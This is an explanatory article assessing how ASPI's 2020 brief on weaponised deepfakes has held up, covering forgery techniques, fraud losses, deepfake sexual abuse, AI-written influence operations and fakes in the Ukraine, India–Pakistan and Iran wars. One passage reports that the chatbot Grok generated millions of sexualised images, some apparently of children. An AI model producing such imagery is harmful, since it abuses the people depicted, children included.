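# "Weaponised Deep Fakes" (2020): the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's warning and how it has held up

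## The brief and what it meant by a deep fake

A deepfake is media made or altered with deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), so that it passes as real. Some of the first public examples date from November 2017, when users of the message board Reddit put celebrities' faces onto bodies in pornographic videos. In April 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *Weaponised deep fakes*, an 18-page policy brief by Hannah Smith and Katherine Mansted on what such forgeries could do to national security and democracy. Smith and Mansted argued that cheap, realistic forgeries would worsen cybercrime, propaganda, military deception and distrust of institutions. They recommended work on detection, on people's behaviour online and on standards for authenticating content, and warned that policymakers had a "narrowing window" to act.

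*Weaponised Deep Fakes* gives no date for that window. *Deep fakes will exacerbate challenges Australia already faces in the digital age*, a companion article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, applied the phrase more narrowly, to government investment in independent media, transparency bodies and fact-checkers. Neither text explains how to tell that the window has closed. The underlying reasoning is easier to check: forgeries get cheaper, more people can make them, and the harm grows with the quantity.

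Smith and Mansted opened with a demonstration, using AI to generate their foreword and its headshot. They copied a sentence about deepfakes into Talk to Transformer, a free website running OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, and took the portrait from an online face generator. The job took about five minutes. The result sounds like a foreword, and a reader in a hurry might not have noticed anything wrong. But it claims that one photo in five is fraudulent, citing an unnamed "academic analysis", and its advice on fake news is muddled.

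Smith was a researcher at ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, which issued the paper as Policy Brief 28/2020. Mansted was senior adviser for public policy at the Australian National University's National Security College and held fellowships at the German Marshall Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy and at Harvard's Belfer Center. The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 and owns it outright, but its charter is to give ministers advice from outside the public service. According to ASPI (2021), its revenue in 2019–20 was A$11.4 million, of which 35% came from a core Department of Defence grant, 32% from other federal agencies and 17% from foreign governments, mainly the United States. The Cyber Policy Centre's sponsors that year included Microsoft, Twitter, Facebook and Google. The brief nevertheless called for governments to make digital platforms detect and label deepfakes.

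ASPI depends more on government money. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists a grant to ASPI of A$45.1 million, running from September 2018 to August 2027. After a 2024 review by Peter Varghese, ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) recorded a planned move to competitive grants from 2027, and Australian Defence Magazine's *Government announces strategic policy program* (2026) reported the opening of a A$59 million, five-year competition for the whole sector. The argument about the institute also continues. In the October 2026 podcast episode *What are think tanks for?*, host Darren Lim mentioned both its "important research contributions" and "controversy over partisanship and independence". The brief relies mostly on press reports and published research that anyone can look up. ASPI's remit shows more in the choice of subject, which puts the security of states and elections ahead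 of private victims.

### How far the definition reaches

The brief defines a deep fake as "a digital forgery created through deep learning". The forger may alter an existing recording or create something new, and the result may be video, still images, audio or text. The inclusion of text was deliberate. The companion article and the notes to an ASPI podcast with both authors, The Strategist's *Policy, Guns and Money* (2020), also include it. One of the brief's examples is a machine-written public comment on a Medicaid waiver in Idaho, taken from a 2019 study by Max Weiss. Every participant in the study thought a human had written that comment.

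A narrower usage has since become common. Roth and Gotsis (2026), in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a research paper for the New South Wales (NSW) Parliament, note that no definition is universally accepted and settle on AI-made digital content that depicts a person doing or saying something they did not. A cloned voice of a premier conceding defeat is a deepfake under both this definition and the 2020 one. The Idaho comment and an invented photograph of an empty street in ruins are deepfakes only under the 2020 definition, because neither depicts a person.

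Roth and Gotsis count chatbots that pose as politicians as a type of deepfake, even if they only produce text, so text can qualify if it is attributed to a real person. By contrast, the electoral offences that NSW enacted in March 2026 cover only visual or audio material, but they include invented people, events and places as well as simulations of real people.

The broad definition has some merit, because Smith and Mansted were most concerned that deception was getting cheaper, and fake text had become cheaper to produce along with fake images. But people treat a recording as evidence that an event took place, which they don't do with an anonymous post. A thousand anonymous posts mislead by seeming to show what many people think. The 2020 definition therefore covers both fabricated evidence and fabricated public opinion, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Watermarking news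 photographs, for instance, doesn't stop anyone from posting fake comments in bulk.

The word "forgery" in the definition is also a problem, because it implies an intent to deceive. The brief describes face-swapping apps and the casting of the dead actor James Dean in a new film as benign uses of the technology, and several of its illustrations are open demonstrations that fooled nobody. In practice, the brief defines deep fakes by technique, and the word "weaponised" in the title indicates the intent.

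### Cheap fakes

The brief also uses the established term "cheap fake" for forgeries made without AI, by slowing, speeding up or splicing material or putting it in a false context. Its main example is a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that circulated in May 2019. Somebody had slowed a genuine recording of a news conference to 75% of its speed, making her appear drunk or ill, and corrected the pitch to keep her voice in a normal range. Experts and some lay viewers quickly spotted the trick, but the clip still went viral, and her opponents used it to argue that she was unfit for office.

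The technique is older than the internet. Before the British election of 1983, members of the anarchist punk band Crass spliced together pieces of speeches by Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan to fake a telephone call full of belligerent remarks that would have embarrassed both leaders.

From cases like these, Smith and Mansted concluded that message, context and audience often matter more than a convincing forgery. This is probably their most useful observation, and the evidence supports it, but that evidence is thin. A handful of anecdotes can show that crude fakes sometimes work but not how often, and a clip that goes viral has not necessarily changed anyone's mind. If the observation holds, deep learning is dangerous mainly because it automates the work, letting people with little skill produce "good enough" content quickly, and only secondarily because it makes fakes more realistic.

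Roth and Gotsis draw the distinction differently, describing deepfakes as more sophisticated and more convincing than cheap fakes. But their own material shows that the two can be hard to separate. In April 2026 they found 2,201 deepfakes in the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, and another 135 items that the database listed without deciding whether they were deepfakes or cheap fakes. The only Australian entry they found is an image of the Victorian politician Georgie Purcell that a broadcaster had altered to sexualise her. The broadcaster blamed AI, but the owner of Photoshop rejected that explanation.

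### How the forgeries are made

The brief explains only one mechanism, the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). The generator, G, turns a string of random numbers, z, into a candidate item, such as a face. The discriminator, D, receives a face, x, which may be real or generated, and estimates the probability that it is real.

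Training alternates between the two. First the program draws a small batch of real faces and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D so that its output rises on the real faces and falls on the fakes. Then it holds D still, generates a fresh batch, and adjusts G in whatever direction pushes D's output on those fakes upward. In their experiments Goodfellow and colleagues used one update of D per round, the cheapest option. Over many rounds the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

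min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real faces in the first term and over random inputs in the second. A perfect discriminator would output 1 for every real face and 0 for every fake, making the total zero, its highest possible value. Each fake that the discriminator scores as real lowers the total.

If a face has probability density p among real faces and q among the generator's output, the best value of D for that face maximises p log D + q log(1 − D). The derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero when D = p/(p + q). A face twice as common among the real ones as among the fakes should therefore score 2/3. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) restates the original theorem that, with the discriminator at its best, the generator has to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the real and generated distributions are.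 At the ideal end point, the distributions match and the divergence is zero. Then p = q for every face, so D = 1/2 and the discriminator does no better than a coin toss.

The brief says the networks compete for thousands or millions of cycles "until real and counterfeit outputs can't be distinguished". That is the theoretical result, and practice falls short of it. Goodfellow's own *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof lets each network's function change freely, whereas real training adjusts the parameters of deep networks, where the convexity that the proof needs is missing. Even if one discriminator outputs 1/2 on everything, and so can't tell real from counterfeit, a different detector may still be able to.

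The portrait in the foreword was generated by a GAN, but GPT-2, which wrote the text, is not a GAN. OpenAI trained it on a large collection of web pages to predict the next word (strictly the next token, a word or part of one) from the words before it. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the word that actually came next. To write, the program samples a word from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. No second network inspects the result, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a statement is true, which is how the foreword came to include a statistic with no source.

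The early face swaps did not depend on GANs either. The usual program trained a shared encoder, which compressed any face into a short description of pose and expression, and a separate decoder for each of the two people. Feeding person A's description to person B's decoder produced B's face with A's expression. The user needed many pictures of both people, a good graphics card and plenty of time.

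Since then, diffusion models have taken over much of image and video generation. In training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to estimate that noise. Subtracting the estimate recovers some of the picture. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A written caption can steer each step because the training pictures had captions. Training is steadier than with a GAN because there is no adversary to keep in balance. Video models remove noise from many frames together so that faces and objects persist from one frame to the next, and some produce the soundtrack at the same time.

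### The seven tools, then and now

Smith and Mansted listed seven common tools and warned that forgers often combine them. The kinds of forgery they listed have changed much less than the software used to make them. The 2026 classification by Roth and Gotsis still has entries for face swaps, lip-syncing, voice cloning and full-body re-enactment.

| Tool | In the 2020 brief | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
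| Face swapping | Puts a target's face on another body; apps such as FaceSwap and Zao | Dedicated swapping software, some of it live on video calls; image editors that follow a written instruction |
| Re-enactment | Lets a user steer a target's expressions; Face2Face, applied to Vladimir Putin | Models that animate a single photograph from a driving video or a voice track |
| Lip syncing | Fits the mouth to new words; Richard Nixon mourning the Apollo 11 crew | Lip-sync tools joined to cloned voices; video models that generate speech and mouth together |
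| Motion transfer | Copies body movements; a reporter dancing like Bruno Mars | Full-body re-enactment; video models that take a reference clip |
| Image generation | Invents faces, objects or rooms; This Person Does Not Exist | Text-to-image models, many of them inside general chatbots |
| Audio generation | Clones a voice from a small sample; Lyrebird, by subscription | Voice-cloning services that work from a short recording |
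| Text generation | Writes comments and articles; GPT-2 | Large language models, including chatbots that can impersonate a politician in conversation |

The claim that people with very little skill could make realistic forgeries was true in 2020 for some types of deep fake and premature for others. "Weaponised Deep Fakes" includes text and portraits made for the report in minutes, but its video examples were borrowed. Apart from those made with simple face-swapping apps, they came largely from specialists: a Putin video from a university laboratory, a Nixon video from an art installation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a think tank's clip of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsing each other. Each of these required footage of the target and a separate source for any new speech.

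Tools that generate video and sound from a written prompt removed most of that labour. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both from 2025, turned a description into a short clip with matching speech and background noise. The user needed no source footage, editing software or voice actor. Showing a particular person in a particular place for several minutes without an error is still difficult. Commercial services also restrict requests for real people's likenesses, so a forger who wants to imitate a named politician may have to run an open model or use older face-swapping and voice-cloning tools.

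## Fraud, sexual abuse and mass propaganda

Smith and Mansted's warnings about cybercrime and propaganda, the first two of their four threats, rely on their argument that cheap, "good enough" forgery lets more people attempt deception.

The argument leaves out the other costs of deceiving people. Suppose a fraudster expects to fool a fraction p of targets and to take a sum V from each. An attempt pays when

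pV > c + k

where c is the cost of making the forgery and k is the cost of everything else, such as finding victims, opening accounts, moving the money and avoiding arrest. AI pushes c towards zero and may raise p, but it does less about k. If c was the main expense, cheap forgery should bring a rush of new attempts. If k was, the same fall in price changes little.

Deepfakes were already becoming quicker and cheaper to make before the brief appeared. In early 2018, a short face-swapped clip could take more than 40 hours to make on a home computer, according to the BBC's *Deepfakes porn has serious consequences*. By mid-2019, *The State of Deepfakes*, by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, listed custom videos for as little as US$2.99 and cloned speech at US$10 for every 50 words. One supplier still required 250 photographs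 of the target and two days.

### Voices, video calls and markets

In the brief's main criminal case, from March 2019, the chief executive of an unnamed British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary after a call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company. Smith and Mansted reported as fact that criminals had used AI to imitate the voice. The story came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. A good mimic could also have made the call, and Ajder and colleagues pointed out that nobody had released a recording or any other proof that the voice was synthetic.

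A much larger fraud followed in January 2024. A finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The worker suspected phishing but was reassured by a video call with the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had built the likenesses from public footage. The worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), roughly a hundred times the 2019 loss.

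Arup's attackers had evidently planned with care, so the case is weak evidence of what unskilled newcomers can do. A smaller fraud is more relevant. *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a US federal judge sent a man to prison for using AI-cloning software to sell a fake celebrity endorsement. The buyers, who had created a memecoin (a novelty cryptocurrency), lost about US$260,000.

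Loss statistics give a better sense of proportion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives a separate figure for complaints that mention AI.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses (US$ million) | AI-related losses (US$ million) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
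| Technical support scams | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | 363 | 13 | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

The 2019 voice fraud and the Arup case resemble business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Only 135 complaints of this kind mentioned AI, and their combined losses of US$30 million were not much more than Arup's loss alone. Reported losses to "distress" calls, in which a criminal uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble and plead for help, came to just over US$5 million.

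These numbers could be too low or too high. They depend on what victims noticed, and some may never have suspected that a convincing voice was synthetic. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't prove that the criminal used it, and the label also covers chatbot scripts, which count as deepfakes only under the brief's broad definition. The FBI compared the US$632 million with the more than US$8 billion lost to investment fraud overall and concluded that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap doesn't show this, because it is just as consistent with most investment fraud not needing AI. The FBI's own description of cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims US$7.2 billion in 2025, supports the second explanation. It attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Those enterprises were holding thousands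 of deceptive conversations at once before language models could do it. The FBI did not track AI separately in 2023 or 2024, so it is too early to identify a trend.

Scam losses in Australia have not risen steadily as forgery has become cheaper, either. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) put combined reported losses from all scams, with or without AI, at A$2.18 billion in 2025. That was 7.8% more than in 2024 but about 30% less than the A$3.1 billion of 2022, even though generative tools had spread widely in between. Banks, telephone companies and regulators were blocking more scams over the same years, so the fall does not show that AI made no difference. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports involving a loss rose by 11.2%, while the median loss reported to the centre's Scamwatch service fell from A$500 to A$400. This fits the brief's argument, since cheaper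 attempts would be expected to produce more losses but smaller ones. The centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* recorded a 17% fall in Scamwatch losses for January to March 2026 compared with a year earlier.

The closest figure for Australian deepfake losses is much smaller. According to Broker Daily's *AI supercharges Australia's scam problem*, the centre linked deepfakes of celebrities to losses of more than A$7 million. The faces scammers used most often included those of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the finance journalist Alan Kohler.

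People overrate their ability to spot these fakes. In Commonwealth Bank research described in Martin's *Human decisions remain the weak link in scam defences* (2026), 89% of Australians thought they could recognise a deepfake scam, but 42% did so when tested. The second figure depends on how hard the examples were, but it gives some support to the "good enough" premise.

Smith and Mansted also warned of economic sabotage, but their example weakens their case. In April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index dropped by about 1% and recovered within minutes. Smith and Mansted suggested imagining the same operation with a deepfake video of the explosion. On 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of smoke beside the Pentagon spread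 on Twitter, helped by accounts with paid verification badges, one of which posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 slipped by about 0.3% and recovered once the local fire department denied the story. One sentence of text from a trusted account had moved the market further than a picture from untrusted ones. Two incidents can't settle the matter, but they suggest that traders were reacting mainly to the source, and image generators don't make it easier to steal a news agency's password.

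### The commonest use

The brief's account of the threats has one sentence on non-consensual pornography, in the passage on cybercrime. In that sentence, Smith and Mansted estimate that 90% of existing deepfakes are pornographic, citing a BBC story from February 2018. But the story contains no percentage, only the remark that "for now, it is mostly porn".

A better source was available in a count by Ajder and colleagues, who found 14,678 deepfake videos online in the summer of 2019, nearly double the 7,964 that Deeptrace had found the previous December. Pornography sites hosted 96% of the 14,678 videos, with 13,254 on sites devoted to deepfakes and 802 on mainstream sites. Every pornographic video they analysed depicted a woman, and nearly all the women were entertainers. Among the dedicated sites for which they had viewing figures, the four largest had drawn more than 134 million views in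 total.

The brief's 90% was therefore about right, if slightly low, despite the citation. The 96% has its own limitation, which people who later cite it tend to leave out. Deeptrace found its videos by searching for the word "deepfake" and by visiting sites and YouTube channels that specialised in them. Because fraudsters and propagandists do not label their fakes, as pornographic sites do, this method was bound to miss the forgeries that most concerned Smith and Mansted. It also left out sound recordings, still images and text. The count shows only that pornography made up nearly all of the openly labelled deepfake video on the English-language internet in 2019.

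Still images were already easier to fake than video. DeepNude, an app that Ajder and colleagues examined, went online in June 2019. For a US$50 licence, it turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. The makers withdrew it within days, after a surge of downloads, but copies kept circulating, and imitators soon charged US$1 a picture.

Nobody has a reliable count for 2025 or 2026, partly because so much of the material now comes from general-purpose tools and never reaches a specialist site. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not separate altered photographs of real people from invented scenes, so the number of victims is unknown.

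Antonio Rotondo, a Brisbane man, used online software to undress women and girls in photographs he had found on the internet, including high school students and participants in Brisbane Fashion Week. He sent images of current and former pupils to a private school's administration address and posted others on websites he ran. He told police that making the images was "fun". He did this from the Philippines, and police arrested him in October 2023 when he travelled to the Gold Coast. A jury found him guilty of 17 offences, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026): 11 of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. In September 2026 he was sentenced to two years in prison, which he had already served on remand, and he stayed in custody on other charges. He had earlier been ordered to pay a A$25,000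 fine for contempt and A$343,500 in penalties for the same conduct, in a civil case brought by Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

William Yeates, a 20-year-old from Adelaide, was the first person convicted under the federal deepfake offences introduced in 2024. He had made degrading sexual images and videos from a teenager's social media photographs, including one from her Year 12 graduation, and posted them on X and another site. In October 2026, a judge sentenced him to two years and three months in jail, suspended on a good behaviour bond, according to The Queenslander's *'Degrading': deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026).

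Neither man needed to deceive anyone, because a fake nude humiliates its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake. Nor did they need accounts with a following or a way to launder money. They had the photographs and knew whom they wanted to hurt, so k was close to zero and making the image accounted for almost the whole cost of the offence. By the brief's own reasoning, cheaper software should have affected this kind of offence soonest. The brief includes both that reasoning and the 90% figure but does not connect them.

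Critics were making this complaint before the brief came out. In 2019, Cox wrote in *Most deepfakes are porn harassment not fake news* that political actors might adopt deepfakes later, but that people were then using them to target and harass women. Henry Ajder told the BBC that the debate was all about politics and fraud, a comment repeated in HuffPost UK's *What is deep fake pornography and is it illegal in the UK*. A reader who took priorities from the brief would have prepared for forged statements by politicians but provided nothing for schools.

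Smith and Mansted set out to write about national security and democracy, which explains the emphasis of "Weaponised Deep Fakes", but sexual abuse belonged within that subject. If the threat of a fake nude keeps women from standing for office or speaking in public, it harms democracy. One of the women whose picture Rotondo altered told the court that women should not have to avoid photographs or "withdraw from public life" to protect themselves, and the judge in the Yeates case also spoke of women's right to take part in public life online. Loss figures would also have given little reason to emphasise sexual abuse, because the damage in such cases is mostly not financial. Extortion complaints that mentioned AI cost Americans less than US$3 million in 2025.

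### The price of a troll

Smith and Mansted expected automation to matter most in propaganda. They described the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg whose employees reportedly worked 12-hour shifts with a daily quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each. Online comments are short and often badly written, so mistakes in machine-written ones can go unnoticed. A companion article in The Strategist predicted that AI would flood online discussion, drowning out real voices or giving extreme views false momentum.

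Using a language model instead of a worker would cut the cost of writing a shift's comments to about 30 cents or less. The quota of 135 comments of 200 characters each comes to 27,000 characters, or roughly 6,750 tokens, since English text averages about four characters to a token. In 2025 Anthropic's published price for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model was US$15 per million tokens written, so writing the comments would cost about 10 cents. The model also has to read its instructions and the discussion it is joining, which adds another 20 cents at 500 tokens a comment and US$3 per million tokens read. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model with published rates of 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written, the whole shift would cost less than two cents.

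The brief put the agency's budget for interference in American politics at about US$1.25 million a month. At 30 cents a shift, that sum would buy more than 550 million comments. The budget figure comes from a 2018 US indictment and covered a wider project that also targeted audiences in Russia and several other countries. The same indictment described staff renting American servers, buying advertisements and using stolen identities. A language model replaces only the work of writing comments. An operator still has to open accounts that survive a platform's checks, get the comments in front of people and hold their attention. False content was also already plentiful without language models. The gravest cases in the brief's discussion of propaganda, killings in India, Myanmar and Sri Lanka, followed the spread of false claims and real photographs with the wrong captions.

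AI can help somewhat to make fake accounts convincing. Smith and Mansted noted that platforms catch bots partly because they lack a convincing identity, which a generated face and some generated text can supply. Their example was "Katie Jones", a LinkedIn profile with a synthetic portrait and a claimed job at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Experts believed that a foreign intelligence service ran it. The portrait had visible flaws, and a call to the think tank was enough to show that the job was invented. According to Ajder and colleagues, the profile had 52 connections when LinkedIn removed it. That may be plenty for spying if they include the right people, but it would have been negligible as propaganda, so the case fits better with the phishing in the brief's crime section.

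A number of influence operations have since used language models. In August 2024 CyberCX, an Australian security company, reported a network of at least 5,000 accounts on X, which it named Green Cicada and linked to China. A language model appeared to be writing the posts, mostly on divisive questions in American politics. Mansted led the company's cyber intelligence work by then, so the finding is good evidence that such systems exist but not an independent check on the brief. The number of accounts also does not show how many people read the posts.

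AI companies have tried to measure the reach of operators who use their models. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI described five campaigns with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm. None scored above two on a six-point scale of impact, meaning that they were active on several platforms at most and had not spread into real communities. A year later the company reported on an operation, probably Chinese, that wrote posts and then the replies to them, much as Smith and Mansted had foreseen. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) covered a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas and used the model to choose when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. The operations reported so far have automated their work without attracting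 much of an audience, though AI companies report only the operations they catch and can see what their customers generate better than they can see who reads it.

Experiments on persuasion help explain why volume has mattered so little. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied a more covert approach with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

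A model seems to persuade people who sit down and argue with it, but a troll farm rarely gets that kind of attention, because readers only glance at a stranger's comment under a news story. According to the brief, though, fake comments are also meant to make a view look popular and push it up the rankings of search engines and social media feeds. Neither experiment tested that, and comments could still have those effects even if nobody found them convincing.

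## Crises, elections and doubt about real evidence

Much of the alarm about deepfakes in 2020 concerned a single forgery good enough to pass inspection and timed to swing an election or start a war. Smith and Mansted thought this unlikely, because the experts and officials such a fake would have to fool tend to use detection tools, look for corroborating evidence, consider an item's source and context, and deliberate before they act. They made an exception for "edge cases" with high stakes and little time, such as a military crisis. A forger might then invent events on the ground, hide real ones by tampering with a genuine data feed, or circulate a convincing video of war crimes to provoke revenge.

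In this argument, a fake does its damage if somebody acts on it before it has been checked, so timing matters more than the quality of the forgery. The brief had no real crisis to test this on, and for its military scenario it cited a 2018 article imagining what China might do with stolen American personnel records. Cases have since arisen in three wars.

### Fakes in three wars

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers also put the message in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) recounted that a Ukrainian government centre had warned two weeks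 earlier that such a video might be coming. Zelensky replied quickly and Meta took the video down. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, quoted by Fortune (2022), ranked it among the worst deepfakes ever made. The Decoder concluded that it had done no damage, while Futurism's *Fake Surrender* called its effect unclear. No account has emerged of a unit surrendering because of it.

The forgery was so poor that we can learn little from this case about what a good one could do. But the advance warning and the president's quick reply would have helped against a better fake too.

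A more successful forgery appeared in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. On 8 May, the day after India's first missile strikes, a video circulated in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitted the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced the footage to a December 2024 press conference. A detection tool scored the audio at 99% AI-generated and the visuals at 3%, so the forger had changed little besides the voice and lips. By then News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal had reported the admission as news. All four later removed or rewrote their stories.

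These professional newsrooms evidently published the video before running the checks in the brief, which would have worked. Alt News noticed that the lips didn't match the words and found the original footage with a reverse image search. The fake lasted longer on X. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) that the two most popular copies had 824,800 and 365,000 views by 14 May. Neither received a Community Note, the user-written correction that X attaches to misleading posts. An AI-altered video of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" got one within a day, and ISD suggested that videos of less famous people are harder to verify.

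Most of the false material in that conflict was cruder. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 posts on X, of which 73 carried Community Notes. It found much recycled footage and many clips from video games. A false claim that India had destroyed Karachi's port drew support from old footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. According to ISD, at least ten Indian news channels repeated the claim.

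On 15 May, after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper had published no such article, and the page appears to be AI-generated, according to Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. An Indian government fact-checking unit accused Pakistan of endorsing the fake deliberately. If Dar was sincere, lack of time doesn't explain his mistake, because the supposed front page was already five days old and a look at the paper's archive would have shown it was fake. The experts in Smith and Mansted's paper check things because they want to know the truth, but a minister may lack that motive when a headline is flattering.

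The Iran war that began on 28 February 2026 produced far more AI imagery. By 4 March, Sardarizadeh thought it might already have produced more viral AI fakes than any other conflict, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*. The New York Times identified more than 110 fakes in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung all published AI-generated images that had reached them through an Iranian agency network. BBC Verify estimated that AI-made footage and satellite pictures had drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*.

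One of the satellite pictures, supposedly showing a destroyed American radar in Qatar, came close to the brief's scenario of invented facts on the ground. Researchers cited by Dawn found that it was an altered version of an old Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, with a row of cars parked in identical positions in both. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that Google's detection tool had found a watermark in the picture. It also noted that missiles really had struck the Qatari base and that genuine satellite images showed damage in Bahrain. Checking was harder because the satellite company Planet Labs had lengthened its delay on images of the region from four days to two weeks. The delay mainly affected journalists and the public, since American commanders don't depend on commercial pictures posted to social media.

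A fake reached one commander-in-chief, Donald Trump. On 16 March he said he had seen what looked like the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln burning and had phoned a general to ask about it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), the general replied that nobody had fired a bullet at it. On 1 March US Central Command had denied that the ship was hit, and PolitiFact found that a post claiming it had sunk had 8 million views by the next day. Trump apparently believed the fake until the general answered, and he described no order given because of it.

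Nobody has produced a case from these three wars of a commander attacking, retreating or surrendering because of a deepfake. The public record may be incomplete, since armed forces have good reason to keep such a mistake secret, but so far it supports Smith and Mansted's main argument more than their exception.

Their argument has a weak point, because corroboration helps only if the forger doesn't control it. Trump's call reached a real general, but when the finance worker at Arup sought reassurance, it came from fakes. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem*, the deepfake researcher Muhammad Irfan argues that the deeper danger is a false input entering a channel that an institution already trusts, such as a forged instruction from a supplier or a fabricated summary given to an official who never sees the original. An AI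 agent might act on such an input without any human deliberation. Irfan's examples are mostly hypothetical, but the Arup fraud followed this pattern closely.

### Elections

The brief's main election example came from a political party. In May 2018, Belgium's Socialistische Partij Anders posted a Facebook video in which Trump appeared to urge the country to leave the Paris climate agreement. The party said it had wanted to spark debate. The lip-syncing was poor and the video included a disclaimer, but Smith and Mansted noted that the disclaimer was only in spoken English, with no Dutch translation. They found no evidence that the video affected the Belgian election.

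Political deepfakes are now common. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database had 114 entries at its launch in January 2024 and 2,201 by 20 April 2026. The rise may partly reflect more thorough collecting, and the database is still incomplete. Roth and Gotsis list several Australian deepfakes that the press had reported but the database lacked, including one of then Queensland premier Annastacia Palaszczuk from the 2020 state election.

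Most of these items may not be attempts to fool anyone. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 study by Walker and colleagues, who took 70 deepfakes of the 2024 US presidential election from the database and sorted them by tone and by whether they could deceive. Of these, 78.3% relied on humour, emotion or cultural references instead of deception, and flattering examples (43.5%) outnumbered hostile ones (34.8%). The other 21.7% were realistic enough to mislead. That is only about 15 items, all from one election, so the exact split is only a rough guide.

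Australian parties now publish AI-generated material themselves. In Victoria in 2026, the Liberal Party ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, naps during the working day. Labor published a Halloween-themed deepfake in which the Liberal leader, Jess Wilson, and One Nation's Warren Pickering threaten to "Americanise" health care. Both appear in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), an opinion piece from the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports truth-in-advertising laws. One Nation's campaign launch featured an AI-generated montage about racial minorities. In *Inside One Nation's Extreme, AI-Fuelled Campaign Launch*, Dib (2026) condemned the montage as part of a display of extremism. The Canberra Liberals had used AI earlier, in a wholly AI-generated advertisement for the 2024 territory election that included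 a fake Andrew Barr, the Labor chief minister.

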